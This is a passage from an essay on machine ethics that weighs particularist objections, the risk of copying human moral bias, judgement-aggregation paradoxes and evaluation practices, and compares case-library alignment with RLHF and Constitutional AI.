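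Language models in 2026 are far more capable than Delphi. They can read a long, unsimplified account, discuss considerations on several sides and revise a judgement when a fact changes. Snoswell and colleagues cite studies in which people rated a model's moral reasoning at least as highly as a human's. They also point out that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict how it will behave, and they describe results on consistency across similar cases as discouraging. Those results come from models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

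### No fixed list of features

Some philosophers would have expected the programs to fail on new content. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that general principles settle what is right in every case. They also hold that the same feature can matter differently from one case to another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. If they are right, no list of features with fixed weights, however long, can cover every case.

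Tolmeijer and colleagues found that programmers had barely used particularism. They classed only two programs as purely particularist: Truth-Teller and a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained on moral cases in 2006. They explain that a particularist program would need training on every possible case or some way to extrapolate without generalising.

Truth-Teller doesn't fit the particularist label neatly, because it starts from cases but ranks reasons by fixed qualities such as altruism. MedEthEx similarly assumed that respect for a patient's autonomy always counts in favour of an option. A program that avoids general principles can still depend on general assumptions about which features matter and whether they count for or against an option.

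One reply is that moral thought requires rules. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson observe in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that anyone who can conclude that it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary can also conclude that it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, so the person seems to be applying a rule about lying to whoever is involved. Kim and colleagues add that particularists accept the use of rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not treat all cases alike. When two cases look the same but deserve different verdicts, a programmer can also add a feature that distinguishes them, as GenEth's designers had ethicists do.

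These replies show that rules can handle many cases, but not that the list of features would ever be complete. A program with an incomplete list gives no warning when a case depends on a missing feature. Particularism is also a thesis about morality, not psychology. People might decide by a short list of features even if they ought not to, and then a short list would be the right design for MoralDM. The objection is therefore more serious for programs that give advice. It describes a difficulty that designers had, though none seems to have abandoned a program because of it.

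Language models have no fixed list of considerations. They can produce considerations that nobody entered in advance and can treat the same fact differently in different contexts. This removes the restriction that particularists object to, but it does not ensure that a model responds to the context correctly.

### Copying people's mistakes

A different objection applies to any program that takes its morals from human behaviour. Kim and colleagues start from the principle that purely factual premises cannot validly imply what ought to happen, so an act is not right just because many people approve of it. Their example is Tay, a chat program that Microsoft released on Twitter and withdrew after it picked up racist and misogynistic language from users. Learning from experts instead may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which professional ethicists' judgements were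 as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's.

MoralDM's designers could defend its mistakes as part of a good description of human decisions. But Blass and Forbus also presented their work as a step towards machines that people could trust with decisions such as driving on a motorway. Psychological data cannot justify omission bias and insensitivity to numbers in a model used to guide decisions.

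The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2017) raised a similar worry, that a program that learns from people will at best reach the current human level of moral decision making. He noted in partial reply that it might do better than any individual if voting removes individual errors. Whether voting helps depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose three people judge a case independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 78 per cent of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than one person judging alone.

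Snoswell and colleagues point to another problem with combining judgements. The combined view can be inconsistent even when every individual's view is consistent. In this invented example, three people consider whether to leave the food convoy on its original route, and each thinks it should stay only if both of the first two statements are true:

| | Food on its way is a promise | The promise outweighs the extra lives | Leave the convoy alone |
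|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for leaving the convoy alone, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that it should be left alone. A program that learned from the votes would have to drop one of these majority views, and the votes do not determine which one.

Kim and colleagues propose separating principles from data. Each plan of action is tested against a principle that philosophers can defend by argument, and machine learning is used only to find out whether the plan passes. For example, a seller might plan to promise refunds and never pay them. Under a principle of universalisation, the test is whether the plan would still work if every seller did the same, and data about customers can help answer that. Olson and Forbus took a related approach with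 their moral axioms. Someone still has to choose the principles in both proposals, and the evidence of bias among ethicists is a reason to worry about that choice too, although critics can at least dispute a principle more easily when it is explicit.

### Who picks out what matters

Psychologists chose what to include in the convoy story when they wrote it, and a researcher chose again when simplifying it for MoralDM. Language models make this simplification unnecessary. They have also largely removed the need to write down common sense, and they let engineers describe a case in their own words.

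In most tests, a person still selects the morally relevant features before the model sees the scenario. Snoswell and colleagues found this in almost all of the 69 papers, and they compare it to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1 per cent. By their assessment, only one paper, from 2021, gives models a raw stream of information. In that paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had programs play text-based adventure games in which some of the available actions are harmful and the game does not indicate which ones.

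A raw version of the convoy problem might be a week of an aid coordinator's messages. Most would concern fuel, drivers' shifts and a broken radio, and one would mention in passing that a second camp has run out of food. A model would have to detect that there was a decision to make. It might also need to request more information, such as how long the first camp's stores would last, but only three of the 69 papers test whether models can detect when they need it.

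These studies share other habits with the work on MoralDM. In all but one of the papers, researchers ask models for verdicts, and in 52 they compare those verdicts with some standard of correctness, often the judgements of crowd workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether its mistakes are reasonable and whether it can justify its answers.

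The older programs had an advantage in justification that language models have not matched. Anyone can find the line in MoralDM's rules that selects inaction. A language model will write a much better explanation, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the ones that produced its verdict.

### Libraries of judged cases

Some researchers now want to guide language models with past cases, much as Ashley and McLaren wanted to guide people. *Case Repositories* (2023), a project with funding from OpenAI, proposes that experts, members of the public and language models assemble a library of cases that record a community's values. An AI system would then consult these precedents in similar situations.

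*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this approach with two common ways of shaping a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and train the model to follow them. Advocates of case libraries argue that people can often agree about a particular case when they cannot agree on a broad principle or its meaning. Jonsen and Toulmin drew much the same lesson from their work with the national commission in the 1970s. The advocates conclude that a library could represent a wider range of people than principles written by one company, and give more specific guidance.

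Such a library would include a verdict for each case, which Truth-Teller lacked, and with language models its builders would not have to do the encoding that limited SIROCCO and MoralDM. Judging similarity would still be difficult. If the library contained both restaurant dilemmas, a model given a third story would have to work out which of the two the story resembles in the way that matters. People could disagree about that even if they agreed on every verdict in the library.
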